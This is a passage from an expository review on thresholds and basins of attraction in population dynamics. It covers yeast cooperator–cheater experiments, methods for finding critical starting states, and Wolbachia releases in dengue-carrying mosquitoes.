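With more cooperators at the start, the culture passes 276 per microlitre well before the day ends. Cooperators then grow at 0.47 per hour and cheaters 6% faster than that. Here are two cultures that both start with 10% cooperators, calculated from these rates:

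| Day | Cells per microlitre, sparse start | Cooperators, sparse start | Cells per microlitre, dense start | Cooperators, dense start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 570 | 15% | 10,400 | 13% |
| 2 | 330 | 22% | 12,800 | 16% |
| 3 | 200 | 32% | 19,100 | 19% |
| 4 | 130 | 43% | 32,600 | 20% |
| 5 | 87 | 55% | 51,700 | 21% |

The cooperators' share of the population rises faster in the dying culture. By the fifth day they are a majority there, but their density has fallen from 100 per microlitre to 48. A model that tracks only shares, such as the replicator equation, would show cooperation succeeding even though the population is about to die out.

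The calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not match the experiment exactly. With these rates, the dense culture would settle at about 15% cooperators, whereas Sanchez and Gore measured 8.6%.

### Similar size, different resilience

Populations without cheaters settled at about 59,600 cells per microlitre and mixed populations at 57,800, so cheaters barely reduced population size.

Sanchez and Gore then tested resilience, the largest disturbance from which a population can recover. They let six pure cooperator populations and six mixed ones settle, diluted them 32,000-fold on one day, and then returned to 667-fold dilution. All six pure populations recovered, and all six mixed ones died out.

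The outcome depended on how far each population was from the basin boundary. The pure populations had 59,600 cooperators per microlitre, but the mixed ones had only about 5,000, because more than 90% of their cells were cheaters. A 32,000-fold dilution leaves 48 times fewer cells than the usual one, so it has the same effect as cutting the density 48-fold before a normal dilution. That would leave about 1,240 cooperators per microlitre in a pure population, which is above the boundary of roughly 440, and about 100 in a mixed one, which is below it.

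Six populations of each kind is a small sample, but all six of one kind survived and all six of the other died. If cheaters had no effect on survival, six survivors and six deaths would split this way only about once in 460 experiments.

Sanchez and Gore repeated the test with ten strengths of shock, again with six populations of each kind. Pure populations withstood shocks about five times as strong as mixed ones did. Cooperators were about twelve times as dense in the pure populations, so their density explains why pure populations were more resilient better than it explains how much more resilient they were.

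A population can also lose resilience without any cheaters. Pure cooperators have their own threshold because they need a minimum density to make enough sugar. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* reports an experiment in which populations of this yeast became more vulnerable to disturbance as conditions approached the point of collapse.

### The same change, made suddenly or in steps

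Unlike a shock, which moves only the population, a lasting change in conditions moves the boundary. In the preprint's model, increasing the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold raises the required density of cooperators from 440 to about 9,330 per microlitre.

A mixed population that has settled at 667-fold dilution has about 5,000. It is safely inside its basin before the change and outside the new basin immediately afterwards, although the population has not changed. A pure population, with 59,600, is inside both basins.

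Sanchez and Gore compared two ways of making this change, with six mixed and six pure populations in each:

| Change in daily dilution | Mixed populations that survived | Pure populations that survived |
|---|---|---|
| From 667-fold to 1,739-fold on day 3 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| To 1,333-fold on day 2, then to 1,739-fold on day 12 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

When they raised the dilution gradually instead of in two steps, all the populations survived as well.

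The intermediate step works because the boundary moves less at first. In the model, a mixed population that has settled at 667-fold dilution is still inside its basin at 1,333-fold, and it then has ten days to approach a new mixture. Chen and colleagues later measured how this mixture changes with the daily dilution. They found that cooperators become more numerous as conditions worsen, because the decline in cheaters leaves them more food. By the time the dilution rises to 1,739-fold, the population has enough cooperators to be inside the new basin.

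The outcome depends on the sequence of outside conditions as well as the starting state, which makes this a stronger form of path dependence. The mixed populations began in the same condition and ended under the same daily dilution, but a sudden switch to that dilution killed most of the populations exposed to it. Returning to milder conditions later could not bring back the extinct populations.

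Hastings and colleagues call this kind of sudden collapse rate-induced tipping, and it can happen even when the final conditions are survivable. Chen and colleagues estimate that mixed populations cannot persist beyond about 2,000-fold dilution, so a population that approaches 1,739-fold slowly enough can survive it. Chaparro-Pedraza (2021), in *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, finds that this can also happen in a model where ecology and evolution affect each other. In that model, a system is less sensitive to the speed of change when plenty of variation lets it evolve rapidly.

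The effect of the speed of environmental change depends on where a population starts. *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* (van der Bolt and van Nes, 2021) uses a model of cyanobacteria and finds a range of initial conditions from which a population collapses only if the environment changes fast enough. The yeast results fit this pattern, since the pure populations started so far from the boundary that they survived whether the change was fast or slow.

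The evidence on speed is weaker than that from the shock test. If speed had no effect on mixed populations, a difference at least as large as one survivor against six would still arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. The populations in the two-step test also spent ten days at 1,333-fold dilution, or about 100 generations, which might be long enough for helpful mutations to spread.

That explanation seems less likely than Sanchez and Gore's, because their model predicted the result without mutations. *Positive interactions within and between populations decrease the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* adapts the same yeast model and finds that mutations are extremely unlikely to save a cooperative population that contains cheaters. But only an experiment that checked the strains for genetic changes could rule out the mutation explanation.

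### Later experiments

Chen and colleagues, including Sanchez and Gore, tested the same strains more thoroughly, following 30 cultures with different starting mixes at each of eight dilution levels, from 50-fold to 1,600-fold. The surviving populations again spiralled towards a mixture. In one culture at 1,333-fold dilution, the distance from the mixture shrank by about 17% a day, and a full turn of the spiral would have taken about nine days.

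Populations recovered more slowly at higher dilutions. At 2,000-fold, two of about 20 populations were clearly heading for extinction after nine days, and at 2,200-fold or more every population died. The starting mix therefore stops mattering once dilution is high enough that no basin of survival remains. These results confirm the main features of the original finding, but they come from the same laboratory.

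Over longer periods, the strains can change. Raj and Saini (2024), in *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation*, grew six mixed cultures of cooperators and cheaters for about 200 generations, starting each with equal numbers of the two. Cooperators fell to about 30% after one day but had reached about 70% in all six cultures by the end.

To check that the cooperators had evolved, Raj and Saini grew them with the original cheaters. After a day, the evolved cooperators made up about half the cells, compared with 30% for their ancestors. The evolved cooperators had extra copies of genes that probably helped them take up more of the sugar they released. Cooperators that evolved without cheaters improved by a similar amount, so the improvement didn't require cheaters. Evolution can change the growth rates that determine a basin boundary, so a boundary measured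 over five days may no longer hold after 200 generations. Raj and Saini used less sugar and milder dilution than Sanchez and Gore, so their experiment doesn't show how far Sanchez and Gore's boundary would move.

The small private share of sugar also limits how widely the yeast results apply. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”* objects to treating the enzyme as a simple public good, since its producers have a growth advantage when they are rare. The objection is sound, and this advantage makes coexistence possible. If cheaters grew faster at every density, cooperators could never recover their share of the population when sugar ran short.

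Density had a similar effect on a different kind of cheating. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, studied another yeast under conditions that favoured fast-sinking cells. Cooperators formed heavy clusters, and cheaters sank faster by attaching to them. When the experimenters diluted the cultures before letting them settle, cheaters met fewer clusters and declined faster. This supports the claim that low density favours cooperators, but it doesn't test for a basin boundary because all the cultures started with the same shares of the two strains.

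Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew a species of bacteria in a vessel with a constant flow of fresh food. The species releases enzymes to digest protein. In their model, cooperators keep no private share of the digested protein, so they never grow faster than cheaters.

Lynn and colleagues started two cultures with only cooperators and four with 10% cheaters. Density stayed steady in the first two, but it fell below the detectable level in three of the others and to a low level in the fourth. After about nine days, the two cultures started with only cooperators contained 3% and 5% non-producers, so starting without cheaters may only have postponed the collapse. The difference from yeast could also come from the species or the constant flow, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the private share.

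## How critical starting states are found

Sanchez and Gore could narrow the yeast's boundary only to the gap between neighbouring cultures with different fates. Equations make it possible to locate a boundary much more precisely. The best method depends on how many variables the state has and on whether the aim is to find the boundary itself, measure the size of a basin or guarantee the outcome of particular starting states.

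### Tracing the boundary in a plane

Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity*, model a platform where content providers compete for viewers. Providers choose high or low effort and earn the same amount per view either way. Active viewers give up some payoff to search for high-effort items, while passive viewers watch at random. The state consists of the share x of providers who make a high effort and the share y of viewers who are active.

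In one of their settings, each viewer has time for half of the items. If x is below 0.5, the equations are

dx/dt = x(0.6y + x − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(5x − 1).

If x is 0.5 or more, active viewers can fill all their time with high-effort items, and the equations become

dx/dt = (1 − x)(0.6y − x) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4 − 5x).

Tracing the boundary takes four steps:

1. Find the equilibria by setting both rates of change to zero. Two are stable: a collapse with no effort and no searching (x = 0, y = 0), and a state where 60% of providers make an effort and every viewer searches (x = 0.6, y = 1). Between them is an equilibrium at x = 0.4, y = 1.
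2. Compute the Jacobian there, a table of how each rate of change responds to a small change in each variable. Its rows are (0.4, 0.24) and (0, −1). Its eigenvalues, 0.4 and −1, are the rates at which small deviations grow in one direction and shrink in another, so this equilibrium is a saddle.
3. Step a tiny distance from the saddle in the direction that belongs to the negative eigenvalue. Here that means adding 0.17 percentage points of high-effort providers for every percentage point of active viewers removed.
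4. Run the equations backwards from that point by reversing the sign of both rates, and record the path. If the saddle is inside the square of possible states and not on its edge, repeat this on the other side.

Step 4 runs backwards in time so that nearby paths move towards the boundary and any error in the starting point shrinks, instead of growing as the paths move away in forward time.

For this setting, the path passes through these points:

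| Providers making a high effort | Active viewers needed to avoid collapse |
|---|---|
| 45% | 73% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 35% |

If 40% of providers or fewer make an effort, the platform collapses unless it starts exactly at the saddle. The share of active viewers needed for survival rises again when nearly all providers make an effort. With 30% active viewers, a platform survives if 80% of providers make an effort but collapses if 95% do. Searching is no longer worthwhile when almost every provider is good, so viewers stop. Low-effort providers then spread, and too few viewers are still searching to reward effort. The same thing happened to populations with too many contributors in the game where behaviour changes the risk.

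Chujyo and colleagues mapped their basins of attraction by following the system from each point on a 100 × 100 grid of starting states. In a regime where active and passive viewers coexist in the long run, they found a much larger basin and concluded that coexistence is robust to a wide range of starting states.

That conclusion doesn't hold for all of the paper's parameter values. With the values it uses to illustrate coexistence, a platform that starts with half of its providers making an effort reaches the mixture if 10% of viewers are active at the start, but collapses if 50% are. With 50% active, the share of low-effort providers falls below one in a hundred million, so viewers have no reason to search. By the time low effort returns, almost nobody is searching. A simulation with ordinary error tolerances could easily miss this collapse because it can't track such a small share accurately.

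### Sampling when there are more variables

A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 starting states for two variables but a trillion for six. In *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) estimate only the basin's volume, which takes far fewer runs. They draw starting states at random from a chosen region, run the model from each one and call the fraction that reaches the outcome of interest "basin stability".

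If the true fraction is S and the sample has T starts, the standard error is

√(S(1 − S)/T).

With 500 random starts, the standard error of the estimated basin size is about 2.2 percentage points for a basin that fills half the region. This error doesn't depend on the number of variables, so 500 starts are as informative in a hundred dimensions as in two, although each run may take longer.

Small basins need larger samples. If a basin fills 1% of the region, 500 starts will hit it about five times, and the standard error is almost half the size of the estimate. If none of the 500 starts hits a basin, the formula gives an error of zero, even though it remains plausible that the basin fills up to about 0.6% of the region. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) uses the Agresti–Coull correction, which in effect adds a few imaginary hits and misses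 to the count.

The speed at which a population returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance doesn't show how large a disturbance it can recover from. Menck and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model of the Amazon, where forest survives only above a critical share of tree cover. As the climate gets drier, that critical share rises and the forest's basin shrinks, but the forest recovers from small disturbances as fast as before. Measuring recovery speed therefore wouldn't reveal that a moderate amount of logging has become enough to destroy the forest.

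The reliability of a sample depends on how the endpoints are classified. Li and colleagues first solved for the three stable outcomes in their protection game, then assigned a starting state to an outcome only if its path ended within a millionth of it. This is safer than assigning every path to the nearest outcome, because a path that had slowed down near a saddle would then be assigned to an outcome it hadn't reached.

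Sampling estimates the volume of starting states that lead to each outcome, but it does not locate the boundary between them. In a model with many variables, bisection can find a critical start. It begins with two starts that have different outcomes and tests the point halfway between them. It then keeps the half whose ends still have different outcomes, and repeats. Ten rounds narrow the gap about a thousandfold. This gives one point on the boundary, and other pairs of starts give others.

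### Finding a quantity that never changes

In a few games, algebra alone is enough to find the critical starting states. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) works through a stag hunt between two players who each adjust their own probability of hunting stag. The same equations describe two large groups whose members meet only members of the other group, like the buyers and sellers. If both players hunt stag, they get 5 each, and if both hunt hare, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing.

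Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of hunting stag. Stag earns the first player 5q and hare earns 4q + 2(1 − q), so the advantage of stag is 3q − 2. The equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 2) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3p − 2).

The growth rate of p²(1 − p) is twice the growth rate of p plus the growth rate of 1 − p, which works out to −(3p − 2)(3q − 2). This expression stays the same if p and q are swapped, so q²(1 − q) grows at the same rate, and the ratio of the two quantities never changes.

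At the saddle, p and q are both 2/3 and the ratio is 1. Every path that leads into the saddle must therefore have a ratio of 1 all the way along. Two curves satisfy this condition. One is the diagonal p = q, along which paths leave the saddle. The other is the basin boundary:

q = ½(1 − p + √(1 + 2p − 3p²)).

If the first player hunts stag half the time, for example, the second must do so more than 81% of the time for both to end up hunting stag. Integrating the curve gives the exact areas, with 73.64% of the square leading to hare and 26.36% to stag.

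Panageas and Piliouras use such areas to calculate a game's average performance, weighting each equilibrium's payoff by the size of its basin. Here the average is 0.2636 × 5 + 0.7364 × 2, or about 2.79 per player. The best outcome pays 5, which is 1.79 times as much. They call this ratio the average price of anarchy. The ordinary price of anarchy compares the best outcome with the worst equilibrium, and would be at least 2.5. (The weights are probabilities only if all starts are equally likely, the same assumption that caused trouble for the cake game.)

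Panageas and Piliouras report more reassuring figures than 1.79, but for a different game. Subtracting 4 from both payoffs against a stag hunter leaves the equations, and therefore the basins, unchanged, because only the difference between the stag and hare payoffs matters. But joint stag hunting now pays 1 while joint hare hunting still pays 2, so the outcome with the larger basin becomes the better one and the ratio falls to 1.15. Panageas and Piliouras prove that the ratio never exceeds about 1.21 in games of this form, no matter how large the gap between the two outcomes' payoffs. The bound does not cover the original stag hunt, because its better outcome has the smaller basin.

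The method extends to a star network, where one central player plays this kind of game with each of many others. Each outer player adds one conserved quantity, and together these can be used to work out where any starting state leads without running a simulation. But most models have no such quantities. The exact boundary in the game with changing risk relied on a conserved quantity that exists only at u = 2/3.

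### Certifying part of a basin

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls as the population evolves, like the height of a ball rolling downhill. If the function has its minimum at a stable equilibrium and falls everywhere else in the region where it is below some level c, a population that starts in that region cannot leave it and must end up at the equilibrium. This proves where every starting state in the region leads without running the model.

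The silver town gives a short example. Let v be the share of traders who carry shells, and try v² as the Lyapunov function. From the replicator equation,

d(v²)/dt = −2v²(5v² − 8v + 3).

So v² falls wherever the bracket is positive. The bracket can be rewritten as

(5/3)(0.36 − v²) + (20/3)(v − 0.6)².

The second term is a square, so it can't be negative, and the first is positive whenever v is below 0.6. Any town that starts with fewer than 60% shell carriers therefore ends up all silver, and these starting states make up the whole basin of attraction for that outcome.

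Sum-of-squares methods use a computer to search for a polynomial Lyapunov function and for a way to write its rate of decrease as squares plus terms that are positive inside the region being tested. *Bounding the first exit from the basin* (2017) lists this among several numerical ways to construct Lyapunov functions, but states that such direct methods are inefficient for systems with many variables and give conservative bounds on the basin.

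The bounds are conservative because the certified region has the shape of the chosen function and must fit entirely inside the basin, so a start outside the region may still be safe. In the two-player stag hunt, the squared distance from all-stag works as a Lyapunov function out to the saddle. This certifies a quarter-circle that covers 17% of the square and about two thirds of the true basin. The fit gets much worse with more variables. For example, the largest ball that fits inside a cube fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten. More complicated polynomials fit better but take much longer to find.

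### Choosing the cheapest sufficient start

Once the boundary is known, choosing an intervention means minimising cost. Suppose that, in the setting with the traced boundary, half of a platform's providers make an effort and 30% of its viewers are active, so the platform is heading for collapse. Suppose also that shifting providers by one percentage point costs 2 and shifting viewers by one percentage point costs 1.

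| Change | New start (providers, viewers) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers only | 50%, 51% | 21 |
| Providers only | 59.6%, 30% | 19 |
| Both | 55%, 37% | 17 |

The cheapest point on the boundary is where its slope matches the ratio of the prices. At 55% providers, one more percentage point of providers lowers the required share of viewers by two points and costs as much as those two points. Recruiting only viewers is cheapest if providers cost more than about four times as much as viewers, and recruiting only providers is cheapest if they cost less than about 1.25 times as much.

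These targets lie on the boundary, so any shortfall would send the platform back to collapse. If each true share could be up to three percentage points lower than measured, the targets should be 58% and 40%, so that the true shares are still just sufficient in the worst case. This raises the cost from 17 to about 26. Aiming higher doesn't always add safety, because the boundary turns upwards once more than 80% of providers make an effort.

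*Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) gives an algorithm for finding the weakest disturbance that would change the outcome, which is the shortest distance from the target to the edge of its basin. This distance measures the target's safety better than the size of the basin does, because a target in a huge basin can still be very close to the edge.

The least expensive way to prevent a collapse may be to change something other than the initial strategy mix. In the bistable example of Wang and colleagues, a population that starts with 35% contributors, a risk of 0.6 and a cost of 0.28 collapses. Following their equations from nearby starting states shows that either raising the share of contributors to about 40% or cutting the initial cost to about 0.21 would save it. In a population of 1,000, that means recruiting 50 more contributors or making contributing a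 quarter cheaper for everyone. If a shared piece of equipment would lower the cost that much, it could easily be the less expensive option. A one-off cut lasts long enough to work because the cost changes slowly in this example.

A higher initial risk can also rescue a population, as it did in the model of Liu and colleagues. This does not justify making a disaster more likely, but it means that lowering the risk before cooperation is established can backfire.

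### When the boundary isn't a simple curve

All these methods are easiest when each basin is in one piece. In continuous time, the basin of a stable equilibrium is always in one piece because a path can't jump over the boundary. Paths can jump over it in models that move in steps, so a basin in those models may be in several pieces.

Bischi and Kopel (2003), in *Long Run Evolution, Path Dependence and Global Properties of Dynamic Games*, describe two firms that each choose how much to produce based on a forecast of the other's output. Let x and y be the forecasts of the first and second firm's output. Each period, a forecast moves a fraction α of the way towards what that firm actually produced:

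new x = (1 − α)x + αμy(1 − y), new y = (1 − α)y + αμx(1 − x),

where μ measures how strongly one firm's output encourages the other's. At μ = 3.4, there are two stable outcomes, and a different firm dominates in each.

Subtracting the equations shows when the lead can change hands:

new x − new y = (x − y) × [1 − α − αμ(1 − x − y)].

If α(μ + 1) is less than 1, the bracket is positive for all positive forecasts, so whichever firm starts ahead stays ahead. This is the case at α = 0.2. At α = 0.5, the bracket is negative when x + y is below about 0.71, and the firms then swap places. If the forecast for the second firm starts at 0.1, the long-run winner depends on the first firm's forecast as follows:

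| Initial forecast for the first firm | Swaps | Dominant firm in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | first |
| 0.4 | 1 | second |
| 0.7 | 0 | first |

Bischi and Kopel report that each basin then consists of infinitely many separate pieces. The two equilibria are no more complicated than before, so studying them alone would not reveal this change. The change also makes the search by halving less reliable, because that search finds one boundary point between two starts but can miss others.

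Boundaries can also be fractal, with finer detail at every magnification. Bischi and Kopel find this in a game where two firms adjust their marketing in steps. When one firm's adjustment speed passes a critical value, the boundary of the set of workable starting states changes from smooth to fractal.

A fractal boundary between outcomes makes individual forecasts hard to improve. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016) explain in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* that if starting states are known to within ε, the fraction with an uncertain outcome is proportional to ε for a smooth boundary, but to ε raised to a power below 1 for a fractal one. If that power were 0.1, measuring ten times as precisely would remove only about a fifth of the uncertain cases, compared with nine tenths for a smooth boundary.

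Estimates of basin size are less sensitive to numerical precision than the outcomes of individual starts. Schultz and colleagues simulated a driven pendulum with a fractal basin boundary at several levels of precision. The outcomes of some starts changed with the precision, but the basin sizes estimated from 1,000 starts barely did. Sampling failed in a more extreme example, where every neighbourhood of a start in one basin also contained starts from the others, and the estimates varied by up to 50%. Schultz and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation at lower precision. If the estimate changes by less than its sampling error, rounding is not a serious problem.

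Even a smooth boundary looks jagged on a coarse grid. *A test for fractal boundaries based on the basin entropy* (2022) measures how mixed the outcomes are in small discs along the boundary and compares the result with that for a flat boundary, allowing for the error from the finite grid.

For real populations, uncertain parameters are probably a bigger problem than fractal boundaries. On the platform with the traced boundary, providers earn 0.12 per view. If they earned 0.11 instead, the saddle would move from 40% to 45% high-effort providers. At 0.10, the saddle and the stable state merge, and below that every mixed start leads to collapse. A target chosen with a three-point margin would therefore not prevent collapse if the true payment were more than a sixth lower than assumed.

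*Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) accounts for uncertain parameters by drawing them at random, within the accuracy of the measurements, along with the starting states. The same idea works for choosing a target starting state. An analyst can fix the proposed state, draw many plausible sets of parameters, and count how often the population reaches the desired outcome.

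## Wolbachia releases: starting a population above the threshold

Since 2011, public health programmes have deliberately moved wild mosquito populations across a basin boundary. They release *Aedes aegypti*, the main mosquito that spreads dengue, carrying the bacterium Wolbachia. Wolbachia lives inside insect cells and hinders the dengue virus. It disappears if too few mosquitoes carry it at the start, but if enough do, it spreads to nearly the whole population and stays after the releases end.

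Only mothers pass Wolbachia to their offspring. Infected females lay fewer eggs, which puts them at a disadvantage when the infection is rare. But when an infected male mates with an uninfected female, the embryos die, an effect called cytoplasmic incompatibility. Uninfected females therefore lose more offspring as infected males become common, while infected females can reproduce with any male.

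### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the infected share of the population, the same in both sexes. Let s_f be the fraction of her eggs that infection costs a female, and s_h the fraction of eggs that fail to hatch when an infected male mates with an uninfected female. If mosquitoes mate at random, the relative numbers of offspring are

infected female: 1 − s_f,

uninfected female: 1 − s_h p.

The two are equal at p* = s_f/s_h. With a cost of 20% (s_f = 0.2) and complete incompatibility (s_h = 1), the threshold is 20%. The infected share in the next generation is

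p(1 − s_f) / [p(1 − s_f) + (1 − p)(1 − s_h p)].

If 30% of the population is infected at first, infected females leave 0.8 offspring for every 0.7 that uninfected females leave. The infected share rises to 33% in one generation and 99% in eight. If 10% is infected at first, infected females leave 0.8 offspring for every 0.9 that uninfected females leave, and the infected share falls to 3% in eight generations.

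This is a stag hunt in which the uninfected females are the stag hunters. They leave the most offspring when no other mosquitoes are infected, while infected females leave the same number however common the infection is. The population would reproduce more without the infection, but the all-infected equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction.

Transmission from mother to offspring may also be imperfect. Turelli, Katznelson and Ginsberg (2022), in *Why Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility is so common*, give the general formulas. If a fraction μ of an infected mother's eggs don't inherit the bacterium and incompatibility is complete, the threshold simplifies to

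[1 − (1 − s_f)(1 − μ)] / [1 − μ(1 − s_f)].

With a 20% cost and μ = 0.05, the threshold rises from 20% to 0.24/0.96 = 25%. The infection can still reach 100%, because uninfected eggs cannot survive once every male is infected. If incompatibility is incomplete, some of these eggs survive, and the infection settles slightly below 100%.

### The first releases

Hoffmann, Montgomery and colleagues (2011), in *Successful establishment of Wolbachia in Aedes populations to suppress dengue transmission*, describe releases at Yorkeys Knob and Gordonvale, two isolated communities of just over 600 houses each near Cairns, Australia. They used wMel, a strain from fruit flies that reduces mosquito fitness relatively little. In early 2011 they released roughly 150,000 mosquitoes at each site, in ten releases over about ten weeks.

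By early March, 88% of the larvae sampled at Yorkeys Knob and 66% of those at Gordonvale were infected. Five weeks after the last release, the infection rate was close to 100% at Yorkeys Knob and 90% at Gordonvale. *Stability of the wMel Wolbachia Infection following Invasion into Aedes aegypti Populations* (Hoffmann, Iturbe-Ormaetxe and colleagues, 2014) reports that the infection was still near 100% at both sites, with a few uninfected mosquitoes remaining. *A decade of stability for wMel Wolbachia in natural Aedes aegypti populations* (Ross, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) reports that wider releases around Cairns have nearly eliminated local dengue transmission.

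The researchers inferred from the rise in 2011 that Wolbachia lowered the mosquitoes' fitness by about 20% and that the threshold was below about 30%. The estimate was rough because they didn't know exactly how many wild mosquitoes there were or how long they lived. The threshold is hard to locate from the success alone, because the releases took both populations far above 30%.

### A neighbourhood that stayed below the threshold

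Pyramid Estate, a part of Gordonvale across a highway from the release area, gives better evidence. Infected mosquitoes appeared there within months. The 2011 article predicted that the infection would not establish itself there unless it barely reduced the mosquitoes' fitness, and four years later it hadn't. *Deploying dengue-suppressing Wolbachia* (Turelli and Barton, 2017) reports that an average of 10.6% of the mosquitoes caught there were infected.

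They use this figure to put a lower limit on the threshold. Suppose that infected newcomers make up a fraction m of the population in each generation. They raise the infected share by about m(1 − p), while the cost of infection lowers it by about p(1 − p)(p* − p). The two balance when

p(p* − p) = m.

The left side reaches its maximum, (p*)²/4, at p = p*/2. If m is larger than this maximum, the infection takes over. Otherwise, an initially uninfected population settles at an infected share of at most half the threshold. A steady infected share of 10.6% therefore implies a threshold of at least 21%.

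The same calculation shows why a slow release wastes mosquitoes. If the threshold is 20% and infected newcomers make up 0.9% of every generation, the infection would stay at 6–7% forever. In an isolated population, a single release that raised it to 25% would be enough for it to spread without further releases.

### Why a release above the threshold can collapse

Immigration can also work against a release. If uninfected mosquitoes keep arriving from outside, they dilute the infection. With a 20% cost and complete incompatibility, the effect is as follows:

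| Uninfected newcomers per generation | Infected share needed at the start | Long-run infected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 88% |
| 15% | 40% | 80% |
| 19% | 51% | 69% |

At 20% newcomers the two shares meet, and with more than that the infection dies out from any start.

In a continuous city, the proportion of newcomers depends on the size of the release area. Suppose the distance mosquitoes move per generation along any one axis is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 m. At the centre of a circular release area of 0.11 km², about 17% of the mosquitoes in each generation would come from outside. At the centre of a 0.52 km² circle, fewer than one in a thousand would. The outcome therefore depends on where the infected mosquitoes are as well as how many there are, as it did for the hunters in a circle.

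Barton and Turelli worked out the spatial theory in 2011. They treated the movement of mosquitoes as diffusion, so that at each place

rate of change of p = (σ²/2)∇²p + s_h p(1 − p)(p − p*).

The ∇²p term pulls the infected share at each place towards the share around it, and the other term is the local gain or loss from the infection. With complete incompatibility, a straight front between infected and uninfected areas advances by σ(½ − p*) per generation. The front advances only if the threshold p* is below about one half, which is also when the infection has the larger basin.

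The front around a small circle has more uninfected territory outside it than infected territory inside, so dilution is stronger there. Below a critical radius, the circle shrinks even if nearly every mosquito in it is infected at first. Turelli and Barton calculated this radius for three dispersal patterns. For releases that reach 80% infection, with σ = 100 m, their results correspond to these areas:

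| Threshold | Critical radius | Critical area |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 162–205 m | 0.08–0.13 km² |
| 30% | 216–261 m | 0.15–0.21 km² |
| 35% | 255–301 m | 0.20–0.28 km² |

The area grows with the square of σ, so mosquitoes that moved 20% further would require a release area 44% larger.

The threshold also makes the spread slow and easy to stop. By contrast, a natural Wolbachia strain in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* advanced by about 100 km a year. Turelli and colleagues argue that this is possible only if the strain can increase from very low frequencies, so that a few flies carried by people can start new infected populations far away. With a threshold, infections started by so few flies die out. Turelli and Barton calculate that if the threshold is 25%, the front stops where the mosquito population ahead is slightly more than twice as dense as the one behind it.

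### Three release areas in Cairns

Schmidt, Barton and colleagues (2017), in *Local introduction and heterogeneous spatial spread of dengue-suppressing Wolbachia*, followed releases of wMel in three parts of Cairns between January and April 2013. All three soon had more than 80% infected mosquitoes, but their later histories differed:

| Site | Release area | What happened over about two years |
|---|---|---|
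| Edge Hill/Whitfield | 0.97 km² | Spread by about 186 m a year |
| Parramatta Park | 0.52 km² | Spread by about 110 m a year |
| Westcourt | 0.11 km² | Stopped spreading, then shrank |

At the two larger sites, the area where at least half the mosquitoes were infected grew by about 70% and 80% in a year and a half, but at Westcourt it shrank by 44% from its peak. A model of a single well-mixed population would have predicted success at all three.

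The evidence for the critical area comes from one small site, so on this point Jiggins (2017) goes too far in concluding, in *The spread of Wolbachia through mosquito populations*, that the experiment validated the theory. The collapse was also incomplete, because the infected share within the Westcourt release area never fell below any plausible threshold during the study. A slow decline fits the theory, which predicts that a release area 10% too small takes roughly two years to collapse, but Schmidt and colleagues say a rigorous test would need several more small releases. Turelli and Barton also co-wrote the field study, and they published their detailed predictions after the data had been collected, although the basic theory came earlier.

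The formula matches the observed speed of spread less closely. With a threshold of 30% and σ = 100 m, it predicts 20 m per generation. The maps of infection gave 11–17 m per generation at Edge Hill/Whitfield and 9–13 m at Parramatta Park, assuming ten generations a year.

The formula can also be used to infer the threshold from the front's speed. Schmidt and colleagues used the width of the front to estimate σ at 115 m and 95 m at the two sites. With their main speed estimates, these values imply thresholds of about 34% and 38%. If most mosquitoes barely move and a few travel far, the front may be about 30% slower than the formula predicts, and allowing for this lowers the thresholds to about 27% and 34%. These figures are close to the 20–30% inferred from other evidence, but generation times are too uncertain to establish the threshold from speed alone.

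Making a release too small is a much worse mistake than making it too large. Turelli and Barton find that the most efficient release radius is typically only 25–30% above the critical one, so a radius a quarter smaller than the most efficient one can lead to collapse. A release area 50% larger than the best one delays coverage of a city by less than 20%. They recommend releases of about 1 km² that quickly reach 60–80% infection. Treating a third of a fairly uniform city this way should cover about 80% of it in less than three years.

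### A strain that cost too much

Another strain, wMelPop, blocks dengue more strongly than wMel but also shortens mosquitoes' lives and kills many of their dormant eggs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Field evaluation of the establishment potential of wmelpop Wolbachia*, cite estimates that put its threshold at around 40% in the wet season and as high as 80–90% in the dry season. They released wMelPop mosquitoes at two sites in Australia and on an island in Vietnam.

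The infection passed 80% at all three sites while releases continued, then fell at all three after they ended. At Babinda, Australia, it was below 10% by 41 weeks after the first release. On the Vietnamese island, 23 weeks of releases brought it to nearly 90%, but 20 weeks later it was below 20%.

Later releases of wMel at the same three places stopped when 60–70% of mosquitoes were infected, and the infection then rose to nearly 100% unaided. So wMel succeeded from a lower starting share than wMelPop had when it failed. This is the best field evidence that the threshold depends on how much the infection reduces mosquitoes' fitness, although the releases were in different years.

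But it doesn't confirm the 80–90% estimate. The traps caught released mosquitoes as well as those born locally, so the true starting shares were lower than they appeared. Rain also continued at two of the sites after the releases ended, which should have kept the threshold below its dry-season level.

Uninfected eggs can survive dry conditions for months and hatch when the rain returns, while eggs infected with the wMelPop strain lose viability. Two populations with the same share of infected adults can therefore reach different outcomes if one has more dormant uninfected eggs.

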